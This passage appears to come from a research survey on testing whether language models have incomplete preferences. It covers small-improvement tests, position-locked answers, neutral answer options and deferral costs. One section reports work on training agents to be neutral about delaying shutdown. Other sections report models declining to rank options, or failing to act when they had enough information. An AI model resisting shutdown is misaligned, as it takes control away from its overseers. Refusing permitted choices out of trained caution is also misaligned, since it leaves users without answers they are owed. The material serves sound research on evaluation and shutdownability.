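Mazeika and colleagues illustrate their account of position-locked answers with an example close to a small-improvement test. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They infer that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000 and used "A" to express that.

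If more money is always better, exact indifference can hold at only one sum. A model that values the car at $3,000 should take $3,001 over the car, and the car over $2,999. This example tested much larger changes, from $3,000 up to $10,000 and down to $1,000. The three results therefore show only that GPT-4o stops picking the car somewhere between $1,000 and $3,000 and starts reliably picking the money somewhere between $3,000 and $10,000. The range in which it always answers "A" could be a few dollars wide or almost $9,000 wide, and exact indifference can explain only one sum in that range.

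Even a wide range would not prove incomparability, because a position habit can produce a wide range in a model with complete preferences. Suppose that, based on the content of the options, a model favors m dollars over the car by 2 × ln(m/3,000) logits, and a habit adds 2 logits to "A". At a temperature near zero, the model then answers "A" in both orders for every sum from about $1,100 to about $8,200. It takes the car at $1,000 and the money at $10,000, as GPT-4o did, but it values the car at exactly $3,000 and ranks every other sum above or below the car.

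A tester can use logits to tell these explanations apart. Buchanan and Foster's correction for position removes the effect of the habit and leaves the lead that comes from content. In the model just described, that lead is 0 at $3,000, 0.6 at $4,000 and 1.0 at $5,000. In a model that has no ranking across the range and falls back on the label, the lead would stay at zero and then jump. The tester would need results at several sums between $1,000 and $10,000 to see which pattern holds.

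### What a utility scale predicts

A Thurstonian model makes the test more exact by treating each option's utility as a normally distributed draw. Suppose x and y split 50–50 and x⁺ beats x in 99% of answers. The even split means that x and y have the same average utility. If every draw has a standard deviation of 1, the 99% result puts x⁺'s average 2.33 × √2 = 3.29 above x's. Because y has the same average and spread as x, x⁺ should also beat y 99% of the time. If the language model cannot compare x⁺ with y and chooses at random, x⁺ should win about 50% of the time.

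Twenty answers are enough to tell whether a model has a 99% or a 50% chance of choosing an option each time. An option with a 50% chance wins 16 or more of the 20 only 0.6% of the time, while one with a 99% chance almost never wins fewer than 16.

The prediction changes if the options can have different variances, and Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance for each option. In the table, the split between x and y is still even, and x⁺ still wins over x 99% of the time. The spreads of x and x⁺ stay at 1, and only the spread of y varies.

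| Standard deviation of y | Predicted wins of x⁺ over y |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 20 | 57% |

A large variance for y can therefore reproduce most of the pattern that incomparability would cause. It takes about 115 answers to have an 80% chance of telling 63% from 50% at the 5% significance level, so 20 would not be enough. Good predictions from the fitted utilities do not rule out gaps in the preferences, because the variances may account for the answers those gaps produce.

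Improving y as well as x removes this possibility. Let y⁺ be job y with $1,000 more salary, and suppose it also beats its original 99% of the time. If y and y⁺ both have a standard deviation of 10, the large variance that makes the choice between x⁺ and y look undecided also requires the average for y⁺ to be 32.9 higher than the average for y. Since x has a standard deviation of only 1, y⁺ would then beat x 99.9% of the time.

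This holds for any variances, provided that the draws are independent. If x and y split evenly and each improved job beats its own original 99% of the time, then at least one improved job beats the other original at least 99% of the time. If y has the larger spread, y⁺ has enough of a lead to overcome the spread of y, and therefore the smaller spread of x. If x has the larger spread, the same reasoning applies to x⁺. So if x⁺ against y and y⁺ against x both come out near 50%, no choice of variances can explain the results.

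### When the improvement is merely easy to see

The draws may not be independent, which leads to the main objection to the test. Choosing between x⁺ and x only requires comparing $61,000 with $60,000, so a model could choose x⁺ every time even if the extra $1,000 carried very little weight in its preferences. Comparing x⁺ with y is harder because it means weighing salary against free time, and noise in the answers could hide the effect of such a small gain.

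An agent with complete preferences can behave this way. Suppose it values an hour of weekly free time at exactly $1,500 of annual salary, so x and y are equally good. Suppose also that the noise in weighing the jobs has a standard deviation of $5,000, and that x and x⁺ share the same noise because their descriptions are almost identical. The agent then chooses x⁺ over x every time, because the noise cancels, but chooses x⁺ over y only 58% of the time. A tester with 20 answers per pair would probably mistake this agent for one with a preference gap.

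Some evidence suggests that language models produce patterns of this general kind. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, i must beat k at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. In the small-improvement pattern, x⁺ beats x 99% of the time and x ties with y, so the condition requires x⁺ to beat y at least 99% of the time. The pattern violates the condition because x⁺ beats y less often than that.

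The experiment tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. In nearly every combination of model and dataset, violations of transitivity exceeded what a single noisy ranking would produce. Significant intransitivity remained when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. In one set of moral dilemmas, the models chose which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

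The researchers suggest that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer, much like the earlier agent that draws its weights at random. If every ranking puts x⁺ above x, but the rankings disagree about how each of these jobs compares with y, the model always chooses x⁺ over x, while y can tie with both.

The study does not establish that the models have incomparable options. Its test assumes that noise is independent and identically distributed across items. A Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each option can violate strong stochastic transitivity, so the test does not rule out the model in *Utility Engineering*. The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated noise from a mixture of rankings.

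The same inconsistency appeared on factual questions. In the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, two rankings placed Denver third among 50 US cities by population, while the ranking with the most weight placed it 41st. City populations have a complete order, so the inconsistency here came from the model's patchy knowledge. The results also varied by model and topic. One ranking was enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas, but it took about three to fit its judgments of which of two jokes was funnier.

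### Designing a test that answers the objection

One remedy is to make the improvement itself a trade-off. Job x* could pay $58,000 and leave 23 free hours a week. It pays $2,000 less than x but leaves three more free hours, so anyone who values an hour at more than $667 prefers it. An agent that values an hour somewhere between $1,000 and $2,000 prefers x* to x but cannot compare x* with y.

An agent with complete preferences that values an hour at $1,500 would gain $2,500 by moving from either x or y to x*. If weighing salary against time adds $5,000 of noise to every comparison, the agent picks x* about 69% of the time against both x and y. An agent with a gap in its preferences that tosses a coin when undecided would pick x* every time against x and half the time against y. These agents are harder to tell apart if noise grows with the amount of time at stake, because moving from x to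 x* changes three hours and moving from y to x* changes seven. Choosing trades that involve similar amounts of time can reduce this problem.

Another way to tell indifference from incomparability is to raise the salary of x in steps and see how the choices between x and y change. The table compares three agents. The complete agent values an hour at $1,500, and its answers have $5,000 of noise. The other two have no exact value for an hour, only a range from $1,000 to $2,000. When undecided, one chooses x or y with equal probability. The other picks a value from that range at random for each answer.

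| Salary of x | Complete, with noise | Gap, tosses a coin | Gap, picks a value at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $61,000 | 58% | 50% | 60% |
| $62,000 | 66% | 50% | 70% |
| $64,000 | 79% | 50% | 90% |
| $66,000 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| $70,000 | 98% | 100% | 100% |

If an agent's log-odds stay flat and then jump as one option improves, the agent is tossing a coin. A gradual rise does not establish that an agent has complete preferences, because an agent that picks a value at random produces a similar rise. Buchanan and Foster found that the log-odds in their portfolio experiment moved smoothly as one portfolio went from worse than a reference to better. This counts against coin tossing in those models, but they could either have complete preferences or be picking values at random.

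The tester can also measure how wide the undecided range is, for example the salaries over which x wins between 10% and 90% of the time. This range is about $12,800 for the complete agent, $10,000 for the one that tosses a coin and $8,000 for the one that picks values at random. Because the complete agent has the widest range, a wide range alone is not evidence of incomparability, and the tester needs a control to compare it with. A suitable control is a job that pays $28.85 an hour for 2,080 hours a year, about $60,000, and leaves the same 20 free hours as x. If a $1,000 raise decides the choice between x and the hourly job but not between x and y, the indecision between x and y is unlikely to come from difficulty with the numbers. A critic could still reply that weighing money against time is harder than multiplication.

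Smaller effects take more answers to detect. The tester needs about 300 answers to have an 80% chance of telling a 58% win rate from 50%. The tester should also ask the original pair again after selecting it, because a pair that split 10 to 10 in a first round may really favour one option by 60 to 40. Measuring an even split to within five points takes about 400 answers.

If the answers are position-locked, asking more often won't help. Each job will get 10 wins before and after the raise, and the position habit alone could explain the lack of change. The tester should instead read the logits, or replace "A" and "B" with randomly drawn letters to weaken any habit tied to a particular label.

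### Uncertainty, vagueness and thresholds

An agent may fail to respond to a small improvement because it is uncertain which option is better. Someone who doesn't know which of two cities is larger still won't know after hearing that one has gained 1,000 residents, even though either one city is larger or they are the same size. A model could be similarly unsure which of two jobs is better if it lacked information about them.

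An agent that satisfies the axioms of expected-utility theory ranks options by their expected utility given what it knows. Adding $1,000 to x raises its expected utility however uncertain the other details are, so if x and y were exactly tied before, the agent should now prefer x. Uncertainty about facts therefore doesn't explain why an agent with complete preferences would remain undecided, though stating the relevant facts in the prompt still makes the result easier to interpret.

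Uncertainty about values is harder to remove. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Wang argues that the choice would remain hard even if the student knew exactly how each option would turn out. A minority of philosophers disagree and hold that either one option is better or the two are equal, but people can't tell which.

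Other philosophers treat the problem as one of vagueness. They hold that "better" is imprecise in the way that "bald" is, and that every way of making it precise gives a complete ranking. It is then true that x is better, y is better or they are equal, even though none of the three is definitely true by itself. For the two jobs, the precise versions of "better" could be the utility functions that value an hour at $1,000 and at $2,000. Choices cannot show whether an agent has a vague complete ranking or a set of utility functions that leaves x and y unranked. In either case, the agent has not settled on a rate for exchanging salary for time.

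An agent might also use a single scale but fail to notice small differences on it, as in Benavoli and colleagues' threshold example. Let x, y and x⁺ have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.1, and suppose the agent responds only to differences greater than 1. It prefers x⁺ to x but has no preference between y and either of the others. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) uses a version of this threshold model, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in the 1950s.

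Two improvements in a row can rule out such a threshold. Suppose the agent reliably prefers x⁺ to x and a still better-paid job, x⁺⁺, to x⁺. Then x⁺⁺ and x differ by more than two thresholds. But if y is within one threshold of both x and x⁺⁺, those two jobs can differ by at most two thresholds, which is a contradiction. An agent that values an hour somewhere between $1,000 and $2,000 would prefer each $1,000 raise from $56,000 to $64,000 and still be undecided between that job and y at all nine salaries. The threshold account could still hold if the threshold is larger when the jobs differ in free time, but that brings back the objection about easy comparisons.

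Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza challenged the argument behind the test in a 2010 paper, *Conflicting Reasons in the Small-Improvement Argument*. They grant that there may be reasons to accept each premise separately, but argue that these reasons conflict and so do not support accepting all the premises together. A tester faces a similar problem if a model ties y with both x and x⁺ while preferring x⁺ to x. The model may not rank x and y, or it may be indifferent in both comparisons, with indifference that is not transitive.

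Gustafsson and Espinoza ask what rationality requires, whereas the tester wants to know what preferences a model has. The pattern helps answer the tester's question even if the tester can't tell which axiom fails. A single utility function can represent preferences only if they are complete and indifference is transitive, so if the pattern is real and not caused by noise, no such function represents the model's preferences.

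*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* presents a different challenge, which can be adapted to the jobs. In the first lottery, a coin toss decides which of two people gets job x, and the other gets job y. In the second, a coin toss decides whether both people get x⁺ or both get y⁺. Each person has better prospects in the second lottery, since an even chance of x or y becomes an even chance of x⁺ or y⁺. But if x and y are incomparable, no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first. Two people with x⁺, for example, are not better off overall than one with x and one with y, because x⁺ and y are incomparable. Ranking the second lottery higher because it improves each person's prospects therefore conflicts with negative dominance, the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's.

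An agent that ranks options by a set of utility functions would reject the principle. When the two people's scores are added, the alternative has an expected total of 157 instead of 155 if an hour is worth $1,000, and 207 instead of 205 if it is worth $2,000, so the agent prefers the alternative. The argument also concerns whether betterness is complete, so even if it succeeded, a model could still have incomplete preferences.

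### Random choice as a sign of no preference

Some researchers take random choice as evidence that an agent has no preference. Ok and Tserenjigmid work out when random choice is consistent with indifference. They call choices "induced by indifference" if there is a complete and transitive ranking for which the agent sometimes chooses each of the top-ranked options in every menu and never chooses any other option.

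Ok and Tserenjigmid give an example with the small-improvement pattern. In terms of the jobs, the person chooses y half the time against x and half the time against x⁺, but always chooses x⁺ over x. No complete ranking can produce this pattern through indifference alone, and they find it much more reasonable to suppose that the person cannot decide between y and the other two.

Their condition ignores how often an agent chooses each option, as long as it sometimes chooses each one. If a person picks x over y 99% of the time, the choices can still count as induced by indifference, although the authors think it more plausible that the person prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake or changes mood. They therefore call the condition "necessary, but not sufficient". It is even weaker for language models, because at a temperature of 1 a model gives every label some probability, so its choices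 always meet the condition. Even the small-improvement pattern meets it if x⁺ beats x only 99% of the time. To use the condition, a tester has to choose a cut-off, such as counting 95% as always.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) define an agent as preferring one option to another if it would always choose the first, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. This definition serves Thornley's proposal in *The Shutdown Problem* to train agents to have no preference about how long they run before being shut down, while still preferring better results within any given running time.

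Cullen and colleagues train such agents by running them through the same task many times and reducing the reward for repeating a running time. They multiply the reward in run i by λ^(a − (i − 1)/k), where a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same running time, k is the number of running times available, and λ is between 0 and 1. With two running times and λ = 0.9, repeating the first choice multiplies the second reward by 0.95, and switching multiplies it by 1.05. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that the best policy chooses each running time equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

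In an example prompt for language models, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. The ideal agent does each half the time. Cullen and colleagues measure how even the split is by its entropy, which they call neutrality. It is 1 if the agent chooses the shorter and longer running times equally often, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Their fine-tuned language model scored 0.96. If its split were the same on every prompt, it would choose one running time about 62% of the time and the other about 38%.

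Entropy alone cannot show a preference gap because, as Wang points out, uncertainty and options of equal value can both produce high entropy. The reward, however, trains the agent to ignore improvements across running times. It depends on the value collected as a share of the maximum available for the chosen running time, so a coin worth 5 after the delay would earn the same reward as one worth 4 if each was the best available. An agent that learned this well would keep choosing evenly between running times as the value of one coin rose, whereas an exactly indifferent agent would start to favor that coin. A tester could check for this difference by plotting how often the model presses the button against the relative value of the coins.

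Success in that check would show that developers can train a model to choose as if it had a preference gap, but not that an ordinary model has gaps wherever it chooses at random, since weak preferences with noise can also make choices look random. People may also randomize because they like mixing their choices, as some of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants seemed to. The definition makes preference depend on temperature. At temperature 0, a model always gives the same answer to a prompt and so always counts as having a preference, while at temperature 1 it never strictly has one.

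### Tests on language models so far

As of October 2026, no research paper appears to have reported a small-improvement test of a language model's own preferences, although informal trials may exist. Wang also concluded that no study had shown a language model identifying options as incommensurable rather than equal. He doubts that choices alone could show this, because he thinks people establish incommensurability by reflecting on values.

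*Right vs. Right* (2024) used a related method on dilemmas between conflicting values. After a model chose an action, the researchers added bad consequences to that action and good consequences to the alternative, then counted how often the model changed its answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B changed their answers in 9–10% of scenarios, Mistral-7B in 21.0% and Qwen2-7B in 31.9%. The changes to the scenarios were deliberately large, and the experiment did not start from pairs on which the models were undecided. The low rates could reflect strong preferences or a rule that gives little weight to consequences.

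*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models handle preferences stated in the prompt. Some questions asked them to compare bundles of items when the stated preferences did not settle which bundle was better. For instance, a ranking of four items does not determine whether the first and fourth together are better than the second and third. When the models ranked such bundles anyway, they chose the one containing the highest-ranked item at least 80% of the time, for every model and type of preference tested.

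If models treat their own preferences this way, applying the small-improvement test only to low-confidence pairs will miss some pairs that the models cannot compare. Adding high-confidence pairs might not help, because a slight improvement to the losing bundle matters under this rule only if it changes which bundle has the highest-ranked item.

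## Allowing the model not to choose

A tester can also ask about gaps directly, instead of inferring them from even splits and small raises, by adding answers that let the model decline to rank the options. This method depends on how the model uses those answers. Developers train many chatbots to stay neutral on contested topics, so a model may decline to rank options that it would reliably choose between if required to. On exam-like questions, it may instead pick an answer that nothing in the question supports.

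### What each extra answer can reveal

| Extra answer | What it should reveal | Other reasons for giving it |
|---|---|---|
| "They are equally good" | indifference | trained even-handedness |
| "It depends" | a ranking that varies with facts the question omits | a gap, or caution |
| "I cannot compare them" | incomparability | ignorance about the options, or caution |
| "Decide later" | no settled ranking yet | hope of new information |
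| Pay to avoid choosing | incomparability | saved effort, or a liking for leaving things to chance |

"Equal" and "cannot compare" must be separate answers because the first satisfies completeness and the second violates it. If a model answers "no preference" on 30 of 100 pairs, its preferences could be complete or could have gaps in all 30. Forcing the model to choose would hide any gaps, because it would have to pick an option in every pair. Separate answers also allow a consistency check. If a model calls jobs x and y equal, it should pick x⁺, which is x with a raise, over y.

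"It depends" should also be a separate answer option. An agent that values a free hour per week at exactly $1,500 of annual salary ranks every pair of jobs, but if asked whether salary or free time matters more, it should say that it depends on how much of each is on offer. The completeness axiom applies to fully described options, so "it depends" is weak evidence of incomplete preferences when the question is about general values. It is stronger evidence when the question describes two specific jobs and states that they are alike in every other respect.

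### Neutral answers about values

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how such answers change what 24 language models appear to value. It used 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which Chiu and colleagues (2025) had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. It ranked the values for each model in two ways.

The stated ranking came from asking the model which of two values should take priority, for every pair of values and in five wordings. The more often a value won, the higher it ranked. The chosen ranking came from giving the model 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must take one of two actions. The values behind the chosen action counted as winners and those behind the other action as losers, and these results were turned into a ranking with Elo ratings, the scoring method used in competitive chess.

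The forced format required the model to choose one of two options, while the expanded format also let it answer that the two were equal, or that it depended or it could not decide. Another model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the replies into categories. The researchers then left the neutral answers out of both rankings.

When the models could give a neutral answer about abstract values, they did so 48.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "depends", while Gemma-3-4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time. In the dilemmas, versions of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers nearly every time.

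The researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Stated values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| forced | forced | varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| neutral answers allowed | forced | markedly higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| neutral answers allowed | neutral answers allowed | near zero or negative for many models |

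For 16 values without ties, the correlation is 1 − Σd²/680, where d is the difference between a value's two ranks. Llama's change in correlation therefore means the typical difference (root mean square) fell from about 5.8 places to 3.6.

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the increase to neutral answers filtering out weak or undecided comparisons. A forced answer on such a pair adds a win that has little to do with what the model does in a dilemma. This is plausible, but the filter would work equally well whether the discarded pairs reflected indifference or incomparability. A useful control would delete the same number of forced answers at random. If the correlation then stayed near 0.2, the increase would come from the particular pairs on which the model declined to choose.

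The drop in the last row can be explained more simply by a shortage of choices than by a conflict between what models say and what they do. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model at exactly 99% would stay in, with only 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas left to rank 16 values. The researchers acknowledge that a correlation based on so few choices is hard to interpret.

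They also checked whether these correlations rose with capability in the 16 models that have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. More capable models showed closer agreement only in the format that allowed neutral answers for stated values but not in the dilemmas. In that format, the rank correlation between agreement and capability was 0.58 (p = 0.02), but the linear correlation was 0.42 (p = 0.11). This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 16 models and the relationship was tested in three formats.

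Two features of the prompts make the neutrality rates an unreliable measure of gaps in a model's preferences. "It depends" and "I cannot decide" are combined in one answer, so a model with a complete ranking of specific cases could give it every time. The neutral answers are also always options C and D. A model that picked its letter at random would be neutral half the time, and one with a habit of answering "D" would always be neutral. Swapping the two values does not reveal such a habit, so the tester would also have to change the position of the neutral answers.

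### Equal lives and unequal forced answers

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) showed in *Randomness, Not Representation* how much a single neutral answer can change a result. Mazeika and colleagues had concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries on two scales, a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle and a four-point scale with no middle option. They asked about every pair of countries in both orders, three times each, at a temperature of 1.

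On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison, which gave each country a score of exactly 0.50. On the four-point scale, it favoured some countries over others. Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced hierarchy comes largely from the question format rather than from a stable bias in the model. They note that they averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates between lives from fitted utility curves. Their study therefore reproduces the general finding by a different method.

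The result undermines the claim that GPT-4o would state such a ranking if it had the choice, but the forced answers still have some meaning. If the model valued all lives equally and broke ties at random, each country should score about 0.50 on the four-point scale too. Uneven scores suggest that something about the countries determined the answers, perhaps associations from the training text. Whether that counts as a preference depends on Mandler's distinction between choice and judgement, since the model may choose unequally when forced and still judge the lives equal.

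An answer of "No preference" doesn't show why the model is neutral. The model might value lives in each country equally, be unable to compare them, or have been trained not to rank nationalities. A tester could check the first explanation by changing the numbers. A model that values each life equally should save 1,000 people in one country over ten in another. If the model still answered "No preference", that answer could not mean it values each life equally.

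The effect was smaller on a less sensitive topic. Khan and colleagues had five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare job applicants' cover letters written to express contrasting cultural values. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales shifted the average rating significantly (p < 0.01) on four of six cultural dimensions, but the averages on the three scales had a standard deviation of at most 0.088, on a range from 0 to 1. The number of neutral answers could still have changed a lot, because replacing equal numbers of votes for each side with neutral votes doesn't change the average.

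### Questions where "can't decide" is correct

Nobody knows in advance which of a model's own preferences have gaps, so a tester cannot mark its neutral answers right or wrong. Asking about someone else's preferences avoids this problem. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* does this with comparisons between bundles of items. When a person's ranking of single items did not determine which bundle was better, the four models tested answered "Can't decide" in only 0% to 20% of cases, depending on the model and the type of ranking.

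The models could read the rankings. On matched questions that did have an answer, they scored 100% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and ranking type, and 85% in the other. The notation did not cause the low rates either. When the researchers described a diner's favourite dishes in ordinary sentences, GPT-5.2 never identified the question as open, and GPT-OSS-120B did so 2% of the time. Both identified the problem in 33% to 53% of cases when one of the items was missing from the ranking. Finding a missing item doesn't require working out which comparisons the ranking implies.

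The researchers also considered a more generous score, which accepted an answer if the model said it was making an assumption. This raised no model's score by more than 17 percentage points. However, their prompt is flawed as a test of completeness because it told the models to answer "Can't decide" if there was "no preference", which merges indifference with the absence of a ranking.

Another task shows that an explicit option not to choose can both help and harm the same model. The researchers listed 150 of a person's comparisons among 100 items and asked which of two items the person preferred. A chain of comparisons linked the two items in some pairs but not in others. The models answered either freely or from a list that included "not enough information". The table gives the share of correct answers.

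| Model | No link, free answer | No link, option listed | Linked, free answer | Linked, option listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

With the option not to choose listed, Claude went from identifying none of the gaps to identifying all of them, but it also reported gaps where the comparisons determined an answer. Only Gemini used the option accurately both when there was a gap and when there wasn't.

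These two error rates determine what a neutral answer is worth. Let q be the true share of incomparable pairs, h the rate at which the model declines on those pairs, and f the rate at which it declines on pairs it can compare. The tester observes a rate of

r = qh + (1 − q)f, so q = (r − f)/(h − f).

For Claude with the option listed, h is 1 and, if all its errors on linked pairs were false reports of a gap, f is about two-thirds. Declining on 67% of pairs would then indicate no gaps, and declining on 83% would indicate gaps in half of them. With free answers, h and f are both zero, so the model would never decline, however many gaps there were. The calculation assumes that the model declines at the same rates about its own preferences as about the person's, which a tester can't take for granted.

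Models can therefore abstain too much on values and too little on logic, probably because they respond to the kind of question as well as to its content. A moral dilemma resembles a contested topic on which a chatbot should not take sides, while a list of rankings resembles an exam, and most benchmarks don't penalize wrong guesses. This explanation is tentative because the experiments on values and on rankings used different prompts and models. Models also don't always abstain too much on values. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* cites work by Dickerson and colleagues (2026) on who should receive a kidney, where models failed to show the indecision that people express on hard cases.

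### When a missing comparison does not matter

An agent with a gap in its preferences can often still choose. Suppose job z pays $70,000 and leaves 35 free hours a week. An agent that cannot compare jobs x and y should still choose z, because z has higher pay and more free time than either. Declining to choose from a menu is reasonable only if the missing comparison affects which option is best.

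Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built 4,320 tasks around this point, including scheduling meetings and choosing an apartment. In some tasks, they removed a single comparison from a ranking, which left two possible complete rankings. The model was supposed to act if the same action was acceptable under both, and otherwise to ask about the missing comparison. Other tasks left the group's objective open or imposed constraints that no action could meet. In half of the tasks, the model had enough information to act.

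GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of tasks, but in 303 of its 321 errors it failed to act when it could have. It erred on 14% of the tasks that called for action and under 1% of the rest. Claude 5 Sonnet had the same tendency, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks that called for action.

These models are newer than those that ranked the bundles, and they err in the opposite direction. Models may not have become more cautious, though, because the instructions in this experiment offered asking as a possible response. Li and colleagues found that the wording of those instructions had a large effect. They used 540 pairs of similar tasks, in which one task called for action and the other for a question or a change of constraints. GPT-6 Astra got both right in 76.67% of pairs under the original instructions, and in 98.33% of the same pairs when the instructions spelled out what each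 response had to contain. Testers who report how often a model declines should therefore publish the full response instructions too.

### What people pay to avoid a choice

If declining is free, people may decline to save themselves the effort of thinking, so economists have charged them for declining. For example, suppose the tester lets the agent leave the choice between jobs x and y to a fair coin, but takes $1,000 a year off the salary of whichever job comes up. An agent that finds the jobs equally good refuses the coin, because it would give up $1,000 a year for nothing.

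The agent that values an hour at anything from $1,000 to $2,000 may accept. On its two utility functions, the coin scores 76.5 and 101.5 after the deduction. Job x scores 80 and 100, and job y scores 75 and 105, so the coin beats each job on one function and loses on the other. This remains true until the price reaches $2,500. Above that price, both jobs beat the coin on both functions.

An agent with incomplete preferences may pay to avoid choosing, but its preferences don't require it to. Refusing to pay therefore doesn't prove that preferences are complete, and the share of people who pay will tend to understate how many have incomplete preferences. Paying doesn't prove that preferences are incomplete either, because some people like to randomise.

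Danan and Ziegelmeyer applied their pay-to-postpone criterion, which Cailloux and Destercke cite, to people choosing between lotteries and concluded that the participants' preferences were significantly incomplete. Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with real goods in which one group had to choose and another could defer at a small cost. Those who could defer were generally more consistent in the choices they did make. Part of that gain may come from selection, since people who defer the hard choices leave the easier ones in the data. Selection may also explain some of the rise in Llama's correlation when it could be neutral about abstract values.

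Cettolin and Riedl (2019) offered people a bet with a known chance of winning and a bet with an unknown chance, and let them leave the choice to a random device. They varied the known chance. Someone who maximises expected utility can be indifferent at only one value of it, but a substantial number of participants chose the device at several values, which points either to incomplete preferences or to a liking for randomisation.

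In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti let people leave gambles unranked and paid them according to preferences estimated from the rankings they gave. About 40% of participants left some gambles unranked, though infrequently. The results were similar when the odds were objective, so vague beliefs about the odds cannot fully explain them. When the researchers forced people to choose, inconsistencies and reversals became more common.

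### Separating conflict from indifference

People can be undecided because neither option matters to them or because both matter a great deal. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) illustrates the difference with a choice about what a runaway trolley should spare. Someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag is indifferent, while someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers is in conflict.

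Their model gives each of a person's priorities a weight ωⱼ and a lead Δⱼ, which is positive if the priority favours the first option and negative if it favours the second. Two sums then describe the choice:

r = Σ ωⱼ|Δⱼ|, the total strength of the reasons, and κ = Σ ωⱼΔⱼ, the balance between them.

The person is indifferent if r is below a threshold. If r is above it but the size of the balance κ relative to r is below a second threshold, the person is in conflict. Otherwise, they have a preference. For example, when two priorities have equal weights and both thresholds are 0.25, an option that leads by 3 on one priority and trails by 2 on the other gives an r of 2.5 and a κ of 0.5. The ratio κ/r is 0.2, so the person is in conflict. If the option instead leads by 0.1 on one and trails by 0.1 on the other, r is 0.1, so the person is indifferent.

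Conflict in this sense is close to incomparability but not the same. Someone who has settled on equal weights and faces leads of 3 and −3 ranks the options as exactly equal, which satisfies the completeness axiom. This person still counts as conflicted in the model because the reasons on each side are strong. Someone with complete preferences could therefore answer "I am torn", so asking how hard the choice feels can't replace asking whether the options are equal.

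Flanigan and Si looked for evidence that people experience such states by recoding 20 interviews from an earlier study, in which people talked through three choices between kidney patients. They coded for signs of indecision such as hedging, going back and forth, and discomfort. Eighteen people showed at least one sign, and eight did so in two or more choices. These signs show that people hesitated, but not whether they did so because of conflict or indifference.

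The rest of their evidence comes from simulations in which a learning program tried to recover a simulated person's weights from answers to paired comparisons. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions when the person could report conflict and indifference, on a scale where the maximum is 2. With forced answers the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, and it was 0.34 when the program discarded the undecided answers. Discarding them biases the sample because the remaining comparisons are not a random selection. This is another reason to be cautious about rankings that leave out neutral answers, as those in *Mind the Gap* do.

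Merging conflict and indifference into a single answer made almost no difference to how fast the program learned. A designer who only wants to predict choices can therefore use one "undecided" answer, but someone testing for completeness has to keep the two separate. Flanigan and Si caution that their simulated people report indecision accurately apart from some noise, whereas real people might overuse the answer to avoid effort.

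### Telling a gap from trained caution

Training can lead a language model to overuse the option not to choose. The model may learn that ranking human lives, religions or political parties is inappropriate, and then decline even when it tends to favor one outcome. It could even have complete preferences and still decline, because it prefers declining to naming either option. Its refusal would then show a preference about what to say, not how it ranks the outcomes.

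The differences between model families in *Mind the Gap* fit this explanation. Given the same questions, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly kept picking a side, while the Mistral models hardly ever did in the dilemmas. Differences in training are a likely cause, although the families could also differ in how many gaps they have.

Several controls help to separate caution from a gap between x and y.

| Control | Model with a gap | Cautious model |
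|---|---|---|
| x against x⁺, an easy pair | picks x⁺ | may decline |
| x against itself | "equal" | may say "cannot compare" |
| x against y in less sensitive wording | still declines | may pick one |
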